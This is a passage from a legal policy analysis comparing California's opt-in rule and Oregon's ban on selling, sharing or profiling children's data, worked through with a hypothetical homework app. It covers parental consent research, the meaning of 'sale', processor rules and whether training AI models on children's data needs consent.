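California could instead require a parent's consent until 16. How much that would help depends on whether parents understand what they are agreeing to, and an experiment with a children's learning app suggests that many do not. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8 to imagine that their child wanted to use the app. Each parent had to scroll through the app's full privacy policy, shown in one of six designs, and then answer six questions about it without looking back. Parents needed at least five correct answers to pass.

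In the best-performing design, which followed the policy with a short series of illustrated slides, 41.7 percent of parents passed the quiz on the first attempt, not significantly more than with plain text. Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3 percent of the parents who failed the quiz in those groups consented anyway. The choice was hypothetical, so parents may have been less careful than they would be with their own child's data. Some may also have understood enough of the policy for their own purposes without reaching the researchers' pass mark. Even so, a parent's consent does not guarantee that the decision was informed.

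In the other three designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and retake it, and 66.4 percent of them improved their scores. California's regulations leave some room for a quiz before consent. They forbid a company to make refusing harder than agreeing, but they don't forbid the reverse, and the two-step opt-in already makes agreeing slower. The company might still have to defend the quiz, because the regulations also prohibit "unnecessary burden or friction" in giving consent. They don't require any test of understanding, and a company that profits from consent has little reason to add one.

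There are also reasons to leave parents out even if they would choose somewhat better. Asking for a parent's permission reveals which service the teenager uses. Opponents of AB 1949, including the California Chamber of Commerce, gave the example of a 12-year-old looking for help with questions of identity or mental health who would be at risk if a parent found out. Their example concerned consent to collection, where a parent's refusal could shut the child out of the service. Refusing a sale should not have that effect, so the argument is weaker here, but the parent would still learn which service the child uses. Checking parents' identities would also mean collecting documents or card details from many more families.

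Another argument is consistency with other decisions the law leaves to young people. In England and Wales, a child under 16 who is mature enough to understand a medical treatment can consent to it, a rule known as *Gillick* competence. *When can the Child Speak for Herself* argues that it would be incongruous if a person could consent to treatment but not to the data processing that goes with it. Young people in the studies reviewed in *Perceptions, attitudes, and concerns of underrepresented groups* generally felt that they should make more decisions about health data for themselves as they matured, and in two of those studies adolescents felt ready to contribute to medical decisions at about 14.

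An app with a million users needs a fixed age of consent because it cannot judge each child's maturity as a doctor can with a single patient. Legislators have chosen different ages. *Record linkage of population-based cohort data from minors with national register data* notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets 16 as the default age at which children can themselves consent to data processing by online services. The United Kingdom chose 13. These ages are only a rough comparison with California's opt-in because they apply to more kinds of processing.

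Children can lie about their age, whatever the cutoff. A 12-year-old who says she is 13 can opt in to the sale of her own data, and a company with no reason to doubt her would not know it needed a parent's consent. In an ICO survey of about 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, 52 percent of the children said they would find ways around age checks to get onto a platform (Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online*). California's device signal should make this harder from 2027, at least on phones where a parent has entered the child's real age.

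## What does Oregon forbid, and what could consent allow before 2026?

Oregon started with a consent rule much like California's but dropped it after 18 months. The legislature passed the OCPA as Senate Bill 619 in 2023, unanimously in the House and by 23–2 in the Senate, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *SB 619 creates strong, comprehensive consumer data privacy rights*. The act took effect in July 2024. A 2025 law, House Bill 2008, replaced consent with a set of bans from 1 January 2026. Suppose again that the brother and sister live in Portland, and that the homework company is large enough for the OCPA to apply.

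### Consent under the original act

The original section on companies' duties, reproduced in Public.Law's *ORS 646A.578*, required a company to get consent before selling a teenager's data, using it for targeted advertising, or using it for profiling in support of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This applied if the company knew that the consumer was 13, 14 or 15, or willfully disregarded the consumer's age. The section required "the consumer's consent", meaning the teenager's own. On that wording, the boy could have agreed in 2025 to the sale of his homework answers without asking his parents.

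Legislative staff told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act required consent for all three uses (Pascone, 2025, *HB 2008 B Staff Measure Summary*). The drafting left some doubt about this, because the words "without the consumer's consent" came at the end of the list, directly after the sale of data. One could argue that they applied only to sales and that the other two uses were forbidden even with consent.

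Younger children came under the rule on sensitive data because Oregon counts everything a company holds about a child under 13 as sensitive. A company that knew a user was under 13 had to handle the data in line with COPPA, which generally meant getting verifiable parental consent. Oregon's definition of processing includes disclosure, so the company could apparently sell the girl's answers once her father had given the consent COPPA requires.

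The rule for teenagers started at 13, and the COPPA duty does not mention willful disregard, so a company that deliberately ignored signs that a user was 11 could argue that neither applied. If that argument succeeded, the company still needed the child's own consent, but a tap on a button might have been enough.

### What House Bill 2008 changed

In the enrolled bill, the final version that both chambers approved, the Oregon Legislative Assembly deleted the phrase about selling data without consent and replaced the age range of 13 to 15 with "under 16 years of age". It also added a paragraph that bans the sale of data about anyone the company knows is under 16. None of these bans has an exception for consent from the child or a parent.

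| Use of data | Age | July 2024 to December 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, targeted advertising, and profiling behind significant decisions | Under 13 | Allowed in line with COPPA | Banned |
| The same three uses | 13 to 15 | Allowed with the minor's consent | Banned |
| Other processing | Under 13 | Allowed in line with COPPA | No change |
| Other processing | 13 to 15 | Consent needed only for sensitive data and incompatible purposes | No change |

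The bill has no transitional clause for permissions that companies already held. If the boy agreed in November 2025 to the sale of his answers, the company could sell them in December but not in January. As in California, the wording suggests that once the boy turns 16, the company may sell even his old answers unless he opts out.

House Bill 2008 also banned the sale of precise location data, meaning data that places a person or device within 1,750 feet. Companies previously needed consent to sell it because it counts as sensitive data. The ban covers Oregonians of every age, regardless of what a company knows about them, so it may be the only new ban that protects a child whose age the company doesn't know.

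### The limits of the profiling and advertising bans

Public.Law's *ORS 646A.570* defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates, analyzes or predicts such things as a person's health, interests, reliability or behavior. The homework app arguably does this whenever it predicts which exercise will suit the boy. But the ban covers only profiling used in decisions to grant or refuse loans and other financial services, insurance, housing, jobs, health care, school enrollment and other educational opportunities, essential goods and services, or criminal justice.

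That list includes scoring pupils' answers to decide who gets a place in a summer school, but probably not choosing the next algebra exercise. It is less clear whether it includes locking advanced lessons for pupils an app predicts will struggle, because the definition leaves open whether that denies them an "educational opportunity".

Several summaries leave out this limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Oregon Imposes New Obligations Related to Location Data and Teens' Data*, a law firm's note, lists "profiling" among the prohibited purposes without qualification. The National Law Review's *Oregon's Privacy Law Update Adds to Patchwork Approach* (2025) says companies cannot profile anyone under 16, and extends the ban to users whose age a company should know, a broader test than willful disregard. The Oregon Department of Justice also omits the limit in its advice to consumers, though it adds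 that companies can still process the data in most cases. The department's slides for legislators, Hilton's *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (OCPA)* (2026), more accurately refer to "certain types of profiling". A company that relied on the unqualified summaries might switch off its adaptive exercises when the law does not require it.

The advertising ban has limits too, because it covers targeted advertising, which means ads chosen based on a person's activity over time across unaffiliated websites or apps. The homework company can still show the boy an ad for graph paper because he has opened a geometry lesson, or promote its own chemistry course because he has finished the biology one. But Oregon's ban goes further in one respect than California's rule on sharing, which concerns passing data to someone else. If the homework company gets a record of what the boy does in other companies' apps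 and uses it to pick his ads, Oregon's ban applies even if the company passes nothing on.

### Where consent still matters

House Bill 2008 left the sensitive-data rule for children under 13 unchanged. The Oregon Department of Justice tells consumers that a business must get a parent's or guardian's consent before it collects, uses or otherwise processes the data of someone it knows is under 13. The girl's father can therefore still allow or refuse the homework app's use of her data, but he can't authorize the sale of that data.

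Teenagers also keep some choices, because a company needs consent to process a person's sensitive data at any age. Sensitive data includes genetic and biometric data and anything that reveals a person's mental or physical condition, religious beliefs, sexual orientation or immigration status. On a plain reading, if the boy tells the app's chatbot that he has depression, the company needs his consent to keep that message. It also needs consent to use his data for any purpose, including AI training, unless that purpose is reasonably necessary for and compatible with the purposes in its privacy notice.

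Oregon defines consent much as California does. Consent must be an affirmative act, so inaction does not count. Neither does agreement through a screen that is meant to impair the person's choice or that substantially impairs it. But Oregon's definition has no rules on the number of steps or the prominence of buttons.

A company must make withdrawing consent at least as easy as giving it. Once a person withdraws consent, the company must stop processing their data as soon as practicable, and within 15 days at most. A more sensible reading of this duty than the literal one is that the company must stop whatever the consent allowed. The OCPA counts both storing and deleting as processing, so under the literal reading the company could neither keep the data nor erase it.

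The duty falls on the company that receives the withdrawal. If the boy had agreed to a sale in 2025 and withdrawn his consent a month later, the company would have had to stop selling his answers. This provision would not have required it to retrieve answers it had already sold to the textbook publisher.

### COPPA as it stood in 2024

Oregon's rule for children under 13 follows the federal act, COPPA, and the regulations, rules and guidance under it, as they stood on 1 January 2024. The fixed date keeps a federal agency from changing Oregon's law by amending its own rule, so the state's standard doesn't include the FTC's 2025 amendments.

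Oregon does not appear to have updated the date. House Bill 2008 restated the whole section and kept the date, which is also in the current text on Counsel Stack. Oregon bills name the statutes they amend in their titles, and the title of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1587* (2026), an act on data brokers, does not list the section.

The fixed date has limited practical effect, because the homework company has to obey the amended COPPA rule anyway. That rule is federal law, and state officials can enforce COPPA directly. But a company that meets the 2024 standard and breaks only a requirement from 2025 would violate federal law without violating this part of Oregon's. The fixed date could also preserve older protections if the FTC relaxed its rule, unless federal law displaced Oregon's standard.

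The date also applies to guidance, so on a plain reading Oregon's standard does not include the FTC's February 2026 promise not to bring cases over data that operators collect solely to check a user's age. The conflict is narrow because Oregon's COPPA duty begins only when the company knows that the user is a child, and by then the check is nearly over. It could still matter for a company that takes several days to delete a 10-year-old's photograph.

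### Why legislators removed the consent exception

House Bill 2008 passed the House 51–0 and the Senate 27–0, and the House then accepted the Senate's changes 56–0, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill in June 2025.

The bill's chief sponsors were House Speaker Julie Fahey and Representative Willy Chotzen, who had earlier promoted a broader bill, HB 3899. According to a digest from the Oregon Legislature, HB 3899 would have banned every sale of sensitive data and brought smaller companies under the act. After talks with interested groups, the sponsors narrowed the proposal to protecting the data of children under 16 and everyone's precise location. In written testimony, Chotzen argued that nobody should be allowed to "buy, sell, or profit from" such information, an objection that would apply even if companies improved how they asked for consent.

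Some people complained that legislators were changing an act less than a year after it took effect. Writing for the advocacy group Oregon Consumer Justice, Osman (2025) replied in *Support for HB 2008 A* that data privacy changes too quickly for the state to wait a few years to see how a law performs. She accepted the narrower bill because laws have to be practical to implement and enforce.

Most of the testimony was about location. Consumer Reports' *H.B. 2008 (Location and Children's Privacy)* (2025) supported the whole bill but devoted little more than a sentence to the sale of children's data. Oswald, Pepper, Hahn and colleagues (2025), writing for five advertising trade groups in *Letter in Opposition to the Location Data Sale Ban in HB 2008*, objected that the bill would take away a choice Oregonians already had, because the law required consent before a company could sell their location.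 The same objection applies to the bans that cover children's data, but the groups did not raise it against them.

The Network Advertising Initiative's *Recommendation to Amend HB 2008* (2025) supported stronger protection for children's data and asked for changes only to the location ban. The Technology Association of Oregon was neutral at the House hearing in April, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Witness Registration* (2025), and in favor by the Senate hearing in May. The bans on uses of children's data met so little opposition that the unanimous votes are weak evidence that anyone tested the case for still allowing those uses with consent.

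The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued against relying on consent. It told the Senate committee that parents and teenagers cannot read every privacy policy, and that those who do read them face a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Its example was the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam. In 2024 the College Board settled with New York officials, whose investigation found that it had improperly sold the data of more than 237,000 New York students in 2019. EPIC argued that under a consent rule, a teenager would have to choose between taking the SAT and keeping her data from being sold.

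The example does not quite support the argument, because New York law already required consent for those transfers. The case shows a seller ignoring a consent rule, not teenagers agreeing to something they did not understand. An opt-in rule can also restrict take-it-or-leave-it choices, as California's does by forbidding bundling. EPIC's point about reading is stronger and fits the British interviews in which 15-year-olds described accepting whatever a pop-up asked.

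Members of the House committee asked how age verification would work and why the age limit was 16 rather than 18, according to *HB 2008 A Staff Measure Summary* (Hendrie, 2025). In February 2026, Coughlin told legislators that 16- and 17-year-olds were still less protected (*Consumer Data Privacy*, 2026).

### Oregon's ban and California's opt-in

A ban is easier to apply than an opt-in. A company in California has to build and document a consent process, and a regulator who doubts that the consent is valid may have to examine every screen. In Oregon, a company can't get around the ban with a misleading button, so the main questions are whether it sold the data and what it knew about the child's age.

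The two states probably differ less for children under 13 than for 15-year-olds, because the cost of checking parents may already make California's rule work much like a ban for the younger group. A 15-year-old can opt in with two taps in California but no longer has that choice in Oregon.

He has lost some chances to receive money or its equivalent. He can't join a panel that pays teenagers for their browsing history and resells it, or get a free month of the premium app in exchange for letting his answers be sold. The OCPA lets companies offer discounts through loyalty and premium programs, but as worded, that exception concerns prices and does not lift the ban on sales. He can still direct a company to send his data elsewhere, because the OCPA does not count that as a sale.

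A 15-year-old may also find fewer free apps. The Network Advertising Initiative argued that banning location sales would cut off revenue that keeps apps free, and would favor the largest technology companies, which can sell advertising without outside partners. It did not apply the argument to children's data, but a similar imbalance seems likely there. A large platform can still use a 15-year-old's activity on its own services to choose his ads, while a small app that depends on advertising networks cannot use his activity on other companies' services.

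The ban also gives companies a stronger reason not to learn a user's age. A company that knows a user is 15 can still ask him for permission under an opt-in, but it cannot sell his data at all under a ban. How strictly courts and regulators interpret willful disregard therefore matters more under a ban.

The ban on profiling may disadvantage the boy more than the ban on sales. Suppose a scholarship program uses software to predict how well applicants will do and awards places based on the result. In 2025 he could have agreed to this. Now the program is barred from profiling him for that purpose if it knows he is 15, even if he and his parents want it to, unless one of the OCPA's general exemptions applies. An app that matches teenagers with summer jobs could face the same problem. Teenagers seem to give little attention to agreeing to data sales, so the protection easily outweighs the loss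 of their power to approve one. Losing the power to approve profiling is harder to justify when the automated decision is part of a service the teenager has asked for.

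## What counts as selling a child's data?

In California, a homework company may not sell a child's answers without opt-in consent, and in Oregon it may not sell them at all. A company can sell data for money, trade it for services, let another company's software collect it, or pass it to a business under the same owner. Both states count some of these arrangements as sales but not others.

### The four elements of a sale

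Under the CCPA's definition, reproduced by AGORA, a business sells personal data when it communicates the data "to a third party for monetary or other valuable consideration". Oregon's law, reproduced by Public.Law, defines a sale as the "exchange" of personal data for the same kinds of consideration "by the controller with a third party". In both states, a sale therefore requires a business or controller to transfer personal data to a third party in return for money or something else of value.

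California defines the transfer broadly enough to include renting, disclosing and "making available" data, so an AI developer that pays to search the children's chat logs on the homework company's own servers is buying data even if it never takes a copy. Oregon's word "exchange" is less explicit. It probably covers paid access too, though a company could argue that it has exchanged nothing if the logs stay on its own servers.

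Chat logs can still be personal data after the names are deleted. A girl who has told the chatbot about her school, her swimming club and her brother's illness may still be easy to identify. Before a company in California can treat data as deidentified, it must also take measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to reidentify it, and bind recipients to the same conditions by contract.

Selling a trained model might also count. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* notes that since January 2025 the state's definition of personal information has included AI systems that can output such information. On a plain reading, the homework company would be selling the children's data if it sold a publisher a model that was trained on the chats and could reproduce that data. Oregon's definition does not mention AI systems, so the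 same argument would be harder to make there.

Oregon's ban applies only when the seller is the controller. It still covers a processor that disregards its client's instructions, because that processor becomes a controller of the data concerned under Oregon Public Law's *ORS 646A.581*.

Oregon's definition of a third party excludes "a controller", which is best read as meaning only the controller making the transfer. Read literally, the exclusion would also cover a large AI developer, because it is a controller of its own customers' data, and no transfer to it would count as a sale. The ban would then cover almost nothing, since anyone who buys data for their own purposes becomes a controller of it. The Oregon Department of Justice's guidance on artificial intelligence (2024) fits the narrower reading. It warns that a developer that buys another company's data set for training may be a controller,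 with the same duties as the company that collected the data.

### Payment without money

Neither statute defines "valuable consideration". The Oregon Department of Justice gives the example of a controller that exchanges customer lists with a third party. If the homework company swapped its list of 14-year-old users for a tutoring chain's list, both companies would be selling data even though no money changed hands. The department says its FAQs are not an interpretation of the law, so the example carries limited weight, but it fits the statutory wording well.

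For California, an early IAPP article took the meaning of "consideration" from the state's contract law, where it includes any benefit that induces a promise and that the person making the promise was not already entitled to. On that view, almost any deal in which a company gets something for data is a sale unless an exception applies. The article suggested that even a research group's acknowledgment of a sponsor could count. It also noted that a nonprofit research group could not be a service provider under the original act. The current definition of a service provider covers any "person", which includes all kinds of organizations, so a company can now give a nonprofit the data under a service-provider contract instead.

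Companies could argue for a narrower reading, described by the law firm Rutan & Tucker, in which a sale requires one side to give money or a benefit specifically for the data. If a shop installs free software to count its visitors, and the software's maker also collects data about them, the shop could say that it never traded the data for anything.

The California Attorney General rejected that argument in a case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which settled in August 2022. Sephora had let other companies install tracking software on its website and in its app. According to the Attorney General, those companies could record whether a shopper used a MacBook or a Dell, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her cart, and her precise location.

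According to the complaint, as recounted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), the provider of one widely used analytics package identified shoppers by matching their activity with data from other sources. It then gave Sephora information to help target those shoppers on the provider's other networks. The complaint described what Sephora received as "free or discounted analytics and advertising benefits" and treated the arrangements as sales. Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data. According to the Attorney General, it also lacked valid service-provider contracts with the companies, so it could not claim that they were merely working for it.

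Sephora's spokesperson responded that the CCPA does not use "sale" in its traditional sense, Courthouse News reported. That description is fair, so a parent who reads "we do not sell your data" in the ordinary sense may misunderstand the promise.

Under the San Francisco Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), Sephora paid $1.2 million without admitting liability, and the judge decided no question of fact or law. The case is therefore strong evidence of how California enforces the law, but weak evidence of what a court would decide after a contested trial. The judgment's description of a sale through tracking technology covers pixels, cookies and the software kits that developers build into apps. It says a company might receive analytics or free or discounted services in return. These terms bind only Sephora, but a homework app makes much the same kind of exchange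 if it installs a free analytics kit and lets the kit's maker keep the children's data for other uses.

### Why California added "sharing"

Until the Sephora case, companies could reasonably doubt whether online advertising involved selling data. Some argued that common trackers such as Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics did not, according to an article on JD Supra. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* says that the Attorney General had declined to clarify this when writing regulations. The first regulations took effect in August 2020, and voters approved Proposition 24 less than three months later, according to the timeline in Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025).

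Proposition 24 made the dispute largely irrelevant to advertising by adding sharing as a separate category that does not depend on payment. A regulator therefore has to prove the purpose of the transfer, but not what the company received in return.

Signing a service-provider contract also doesn't stop a disclosure from counting as sharing, because the regulations always treat an advertiser of this kind as a third party. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's example, a clothing company may hire a social network to show advertisements to women aged 18 to 30 in Los Angeles. But it may not use a service-provider contract to give the network its customers' email addresses so that the network can find those customers among its users. Likewise, the homework company could advertise to parents in Sacramento, but uploading its pupils' email addresses so that the network could find them would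 be sharing.

Sharing covers only advertising, which leaves a gap for AI training. If the homework company gives its chat logs to an AI developer without getting anything in return, and the developer uses them only to train a model, the transfer does not appear to be a sale or sharing, so the opt-in rule would not require consent from the children or their parents. The developer would still need the contract that California requires for any third party.

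Oregon has no separate category of sharing. Its ban on targeted advertising to known under-16s covers much of the same ground.

### Transfers that are not sales

Both states exclude transfers to processors from their definitions of a sale. They also exclude some transfers to other companies, and a few of these exclusions could weaken the protection of children's data if courts read them broadly.

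Under Oregon law, exchanging a child's data with an affiliate is not a sale, because a sale requires a third party and affiliates do not count as third parties. Affiliation depends on control, which Oregon defines broadly to include owning more than half of a company's voting shares or having the power to direct its management. The list of exceptions to a sale also mentions affiliates, alongside disclosures that enable the controller to provide a service the consumer requested. That could be read to exempt transfers to affiliates only when they serve such a request, but the reading is weak because an exchange that is not a sale needs no exception.

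Oregon's exception for requested services can apply to apps with chatbots. Suppose the homework app sends each question the boy types to an AI developer, whose model writes the answer. This disclosure is not a sale, even if the developer is a third party, because it lets the company provide something the boy asked for. The exception does not cover keeping his questions and training the next model on them, because he did not ask for that. California has no identical exception, so the company would normally rely on a service-provider contract there.

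Both states also exclude data transfers in mergers, acquisitions and bankruptcies from the definition of a sale. An AI developer could buy the whole homework company, including its chat logs, and the transfer would not count as selling the children's data. In California, the buyer must use the data consistently with the CCPA. It must also give prominent notice before materially changing how it uses or shares the data in a way that conflicts with what the company promised at collection.

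Oregon's version of the exception covers proposed deals as well as completed ones. It applies when the third party takes control of "all or part of the controller's assets, including the personal data". A court would probably apply that phrase only when a business or a real part of one changes hands, because it is listed beside mergers and bankruptcies. But a lawyer might argue that a database is an asset, so buying only the database qualifies, which would exempt almost any outright sale. California's wording leaves less room for this argument because the buyer must take control of all or part of "the business".

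The last important exception covers disclosures that the consumer directs. If the boy asks the app to send his practice scores to his tutor, the company is not selling them, even if the tutor pays for the connection. Oregon also excludes data that people deliberately make public through mass media without restricting the audience.

This exception could undo much of Oregon's ban. A company might show the boy a pop-up with the option "send my chats to our AI partner" and treat his tap as a direction. The legislature removed consent as a way to permit sales, so a court should be reluctant to let companies use this exception to restore it. The court could distinguish a request the boy makes on his own from one the company prompts. But the OCPA does not define "directs", and the distinction will not always be clear.

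In California, the same workaround would matter most for children under 13. A nine-year-old cannot authorize the sale of her data, but she is a "consumer", and the exception has no age limit and gives parents no role. The better reading is that the specific rule for children prevails, so a company cannot avoid asking the parent by having the child direct it to disclose the data.

### Deals that hide the payment

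A company might try to structure a transfer to avoid these definitions. Section 1798.190 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, requires courts and the agency to disregard two kinds of arrangement.

A court must disregard the intermediate steps in a chain that the parties intended from the beginning as a single transaction to avoid the law. Suppose a homework company gives its logs to a research firm under a service-provider contract, and the firm passes them to an AI developer. If all three planned this from the beginning to avoid the law, the court must treat the logs as going straight from the company to the developer.

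Section 1798.190 also covers a deal from which the parties purposely remove the payment, "but where a party is obtaining something of value or use". For example, the company might sign one contract that gives the developer the logs for free and another, in the same week, that gives the company unusually cheap access to the developer's model. Neither contract looks like a sale when read alone, but a court would treat the deal as a sale if it found that the parties had split it to avoid the definition.

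The phrase "a party" does not specify who has to benefit. An AI developer benefits from receiving free training data, so on a broad reading, a company that cancels a planned sale and gives the data away purely to avoid the opt-in rule is still selling it, even if the company gets nothing in return. A narrower reading would require a benefit to the company that gives up the data, since that is what consideration normally means. The broad reading follows the words more closely. Under either reading, the section depends on intent, which a regulator would have to prove from emails, drafts and the timing of contracts. The section does not cover a company that never meant to charge for the data.

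Oregon's definitions include no comparable rule, but a court could still interpret them to treat two linked contracts as an exchange for "other valuable consideration".

### When a processor uses the data for itself

A controller can give a child's data to a processor without selling it, because the processor is working for the controller. Many vendors also want to use their clients' data to improve their own products, which for an AI company can mean training a model.

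California places most of the limits in the contract. The contract must describe the vendor's specific purposes, not just refer to the agreement as a whole. It must also give the business the right to stop unauthorized use, and any subcontractor must accept equivalent terms. A business that signs such a contract but never enforces it or checks the vendor's compliance may lose the defense that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

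Section 7050(a)(3) of the regulations lets a vendor use a client's data internally to improve its service to that client, even if the contract does not mention this use. The vendor may not use the data to serve someone else. In one of the agency's examples, an email marketing firm may study how a client's customers respond to its messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use the client's mailing list to send another client's advertisements.

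Suppose the homework company's cloud host also develops a general-purpose AI model, which its customers use for tasks such as drafting contracts and writing code, and wants to train it on the children's chats. The host could argue that this is what the email firm does on a larger scale, since the model would learn how teenagers ask about fractions and every customer would get a slightly better product.

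The rule's wording makes that argument difficult. It covers improvements to "the services it is providing to the business", and the host is providing the homework company with storage, not a language model. The email firm may pass on what it has learned but not the list itself. A model that can reproduce the boy's messages is more like the list than what the firm has learned, especially since California's definition of personal information includes such models. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate, which is hard to show if other text would train the model just as well.

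The CCPA also generally forbids service providers to combine one client's data with data from other sources, and training a general-purpose model does this. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the statute lets the agency permit some combining, and the agency's shipping example appears to let a carrier learn from several clients' address lists at once.

The vendor has a better case if it already supplies the app's chatbot. Training on the chats to make that chatbot explain fractions more clearly improves the service the homework company is buying. Offering the improved chatbot to other customers resembles the email example, as long as the chatbot does not repeat what the children wrote. This reading is unconfirmed, because although the agency amended section 7050 in its 2025 rulemaking, none of the section's examples involves training an AI model.

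Allowing the training in the contract might not help. A vendor could cite "internal research for technological development", which is on the CCPA's list of business purposes. But a service provider has to process the data on the business's behalf, and a model that the vendor owns and offers to everyone mainly benefits the vendor. A contract that allows a use the regulations do not allow is not compliant, and under section 7050(e) the disclosure may then be a sale. It would still be a sale only if the homework company received some consideration, such as a discount on storage. If the contract forbids the training and the vendor does it anyway, the vendor is violating the regulations, and the company is at fault only if it had reason to expect this.

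Oregon's processor section has no counterpart to the service-improvement rule. The controller's instructions must set out the purpose of the processing, the type of data and how long the work will last. When the work ends, the processor must delete or return the data unless a law requires it to keep them. A vendor can delete stored chat logs but can't easily remove what a model has learned from them, so the deletion requirement suggests that the legislature did not have AI training in mind.

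A vendor becomes a controller if it begins to decide the purposes and means of processing, or if it does not need to follow anyone's instructions. Oregon makes this a question of fact that depends on the context. If the homework company asks the host to train a model for the company's own app, the host remains a processor. If the contract merely permits the host to train its own model when and how it likes, the host is a controller for that training, and calling the permission an "instruction" should not change that. Whether the homework company has sold the host the data then depends on whether the company got something in return.

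### Six transfers from one homework app

The table shows how these rules apply to six transfers of chat logs or other data about children the homework company knows are under 16, assuming the data is still personal data and the company is large enough for both laws to apply.

| Transfer | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The company licenses chat logs to an AI developer for cash | Sale: firm | Sale: firm |
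| (b) It gives the logs in return for cheaper access to the developer's model | Sale: fairly firm | Sale: likely, but untested |
| (c) It stores the logs with a host | Not a sale: firm if the contract complies | Not a sale: firm |
| (d) The host uses the logs to improve its service | Allowed for the hosting service: firm. Probably not allowed for a general-purpose model: uncertain | Uncertain; probably a sale if the host trains its own model and the company gets a benefit in return |
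| (e) The app runs an advertising pixel | Sharing: firm. Also a sale: likely | Banned as targeted advertising: firm. Also a sale: likely, but untested |
| (f) The company passes the logs to a sister company | Uncertain; depends on branding and on any benefit in return | Not a sale: firm |

The cash license in (a) is the clearest case. It is a sale even if the company calls it a license, because California's definition includes renting and Oregon's covers any exchange for money. Another California law shows that legislators already treat AI developers as possible buyers of personal data. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 361* analysis describes a proposed amendment requiring data brokers, which mostly sell data on people they have no direct relationship with, to disclose whether they had sold or shared data with AI developers. The version of the bill reproduced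 by Sidley Austin refers to a "developer of a GenAI system", and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *New DROP Requirements Raise the Stakes for Data Brokers* (2026) lists the disclosure among brokers' current registration duties. The disclosure requirement would make little sense if supplying training data could never be a sale, though it does not change the CCPA's definition.

In (b), the developer's prices may be enough to show whether the homework company is selling the data. If the developer charges the company $10,000 a month, but only $7,000 if the company lets it train on the chats, the $3,000 monthly discount is payment for the children's data. This closely resembles the discounted services in California's Sephora case. Oregon's customer-list example supports the same conclusion, though a discount given to every customer, whether or not they allow training, would not be payment for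 the data.

A missing contract has different consequences for (c) in the two states. In California, the host would not be a service provider, and the transfer might count as a sale. The homework company could reply that it pays the host for storage and gets nothing for the data, which is perhaps why the regulation uses the word "may". In Oregon, a processor is anyone who processes data on a controller's behalf, with or without a contract. Failing to sign a contract breaks the law there but does not by itself make storage a sale.

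For (d), the safest improvements don't involve what the children wrote. For example, a host that studies how quickly the chat logs grow to plan its storage better is improving the service the homework company buys. Oregon has no express rule even for this use, but a company could reasonably include it in the host's instructions.

The pixel in (e) is a small piece of code that tells an advertising company what a child does in the app, so the company can choose advertisements for the child elsewhere. In California that is sharing even if the homework company gets nothing for it. Oregon's separate ban on targeted advertising makes it less important whether the pixel also involves a sale. Oregon does not count measuring how many people saw an advertisement as targeted advertising, but a pixel that only does this could still involve a banned sale if the advertising company keeps the data for its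 own purposes and gives the app free reports in exchange.

Suppose the sister company in (f) has the same parent company as the homework company but sells test-preparation courses under a different name. In Oregon the two are affiliates, so the transfer is not a sale even if the sister company pays. In California the sister company is probably a third party, because the children never meant to deal with it and it is not working for the homework company. Payment would then make the transfer a sale. Without payment, the answer depends on whether the homework company gets some other benefit, and companies in the same group often provide such benefits without recording them.

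Shared branding could change the result in California. The CCPA's definition of a business extends to a company that a covered business controls, if the two share a name or trademark and personal data. If the parent is a covered business and all three companies use its name, they could argue that they are a single business and that data moving between them never reaches a third party. But the definition makes each company a business rather than expressly combining them into one, and the exclusion from "third party" covers only the business with which the consumer intentionally interacts. A child who uses a homework app may not know that the test-preparation company exists, even if both have the same logo.

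## Does a company need consent to train AI models on children's data?

A company that trains its own model on data it has collected has passed nothing to a third party, so it has not sold anything. California's opt-in rule and Oregon's ban on sales therefore don't apply. This is an inference from the definitions rather than a ruling, but it is hard to read them any other way. (Vendors that train on a client's data, and developers that pay for it, raise the questions about sales covered above.)

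A company may need consent under rules on secondary use and sensitive data. In California, it probably doesn't need consent to train a model that improves the service a child is using, but it does need consent to train one for something unrelated. In Oregon, it generally needs a parent's consent if it knows the child is under 13. For a 14-year-old, whether it needs consent depends mainly on what its privacy notice said and what the teenager typed. COPPA's requirements for children under 13 also apply.

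### California's limit on new purposes

Section 7002 of California's regulations restricts how a business uses the personal data of people of any age. A business may use data for the purpose it collected the data for, if people would reasonably expect that purpose. It may also use the data for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. For any other purpose, it must first get consent through a screen that meets the rules against dark patterns.

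The California Privacy Protection Agency judges what people expect by looking at their relationship with the business, the type and amount of data, how the business obtained it, how clearly the business explained how it would use the data, and whether people could see that other companies were involved. The agency says that someone who provides data while using a product probably expects the business to use it for that product, but may not expect the business to use it for a different one.

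Compatibility depends largely on how closely the new purpose is linked to those expectations. Repairing faults in a service is closely linked to providing it. The agency's example of a weak link is a company that collects data to provide cloud storage and then uses it to research and develop "an unrelated facial recognition service". This is the section's closest example to AI training, since companies build facial recognition by training models.

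Suppose the homework company in Sacramento trains a model on the 14-year-old boy's answers so that the app picks better exercises. He typed the answers to get suitable exercises, so the training is closely linked to his purpose and the company probably doesn't need his consent. If it used the same answers to train software that screens job applicants, the link would be about as weak as in the agency's example, and the company would need him to opt in. A tutoring chatbot that the company plans to sell to schools is a harder case, because it is a new product but does much the same work as the app.

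The CCPA's list of business purposes includes "internal research for technological development", which helps the company's case because the agency takes this list into account. It doesn't settle the case, because developing a facial recognition service is also technological development, and the agency still counts the link as weak.

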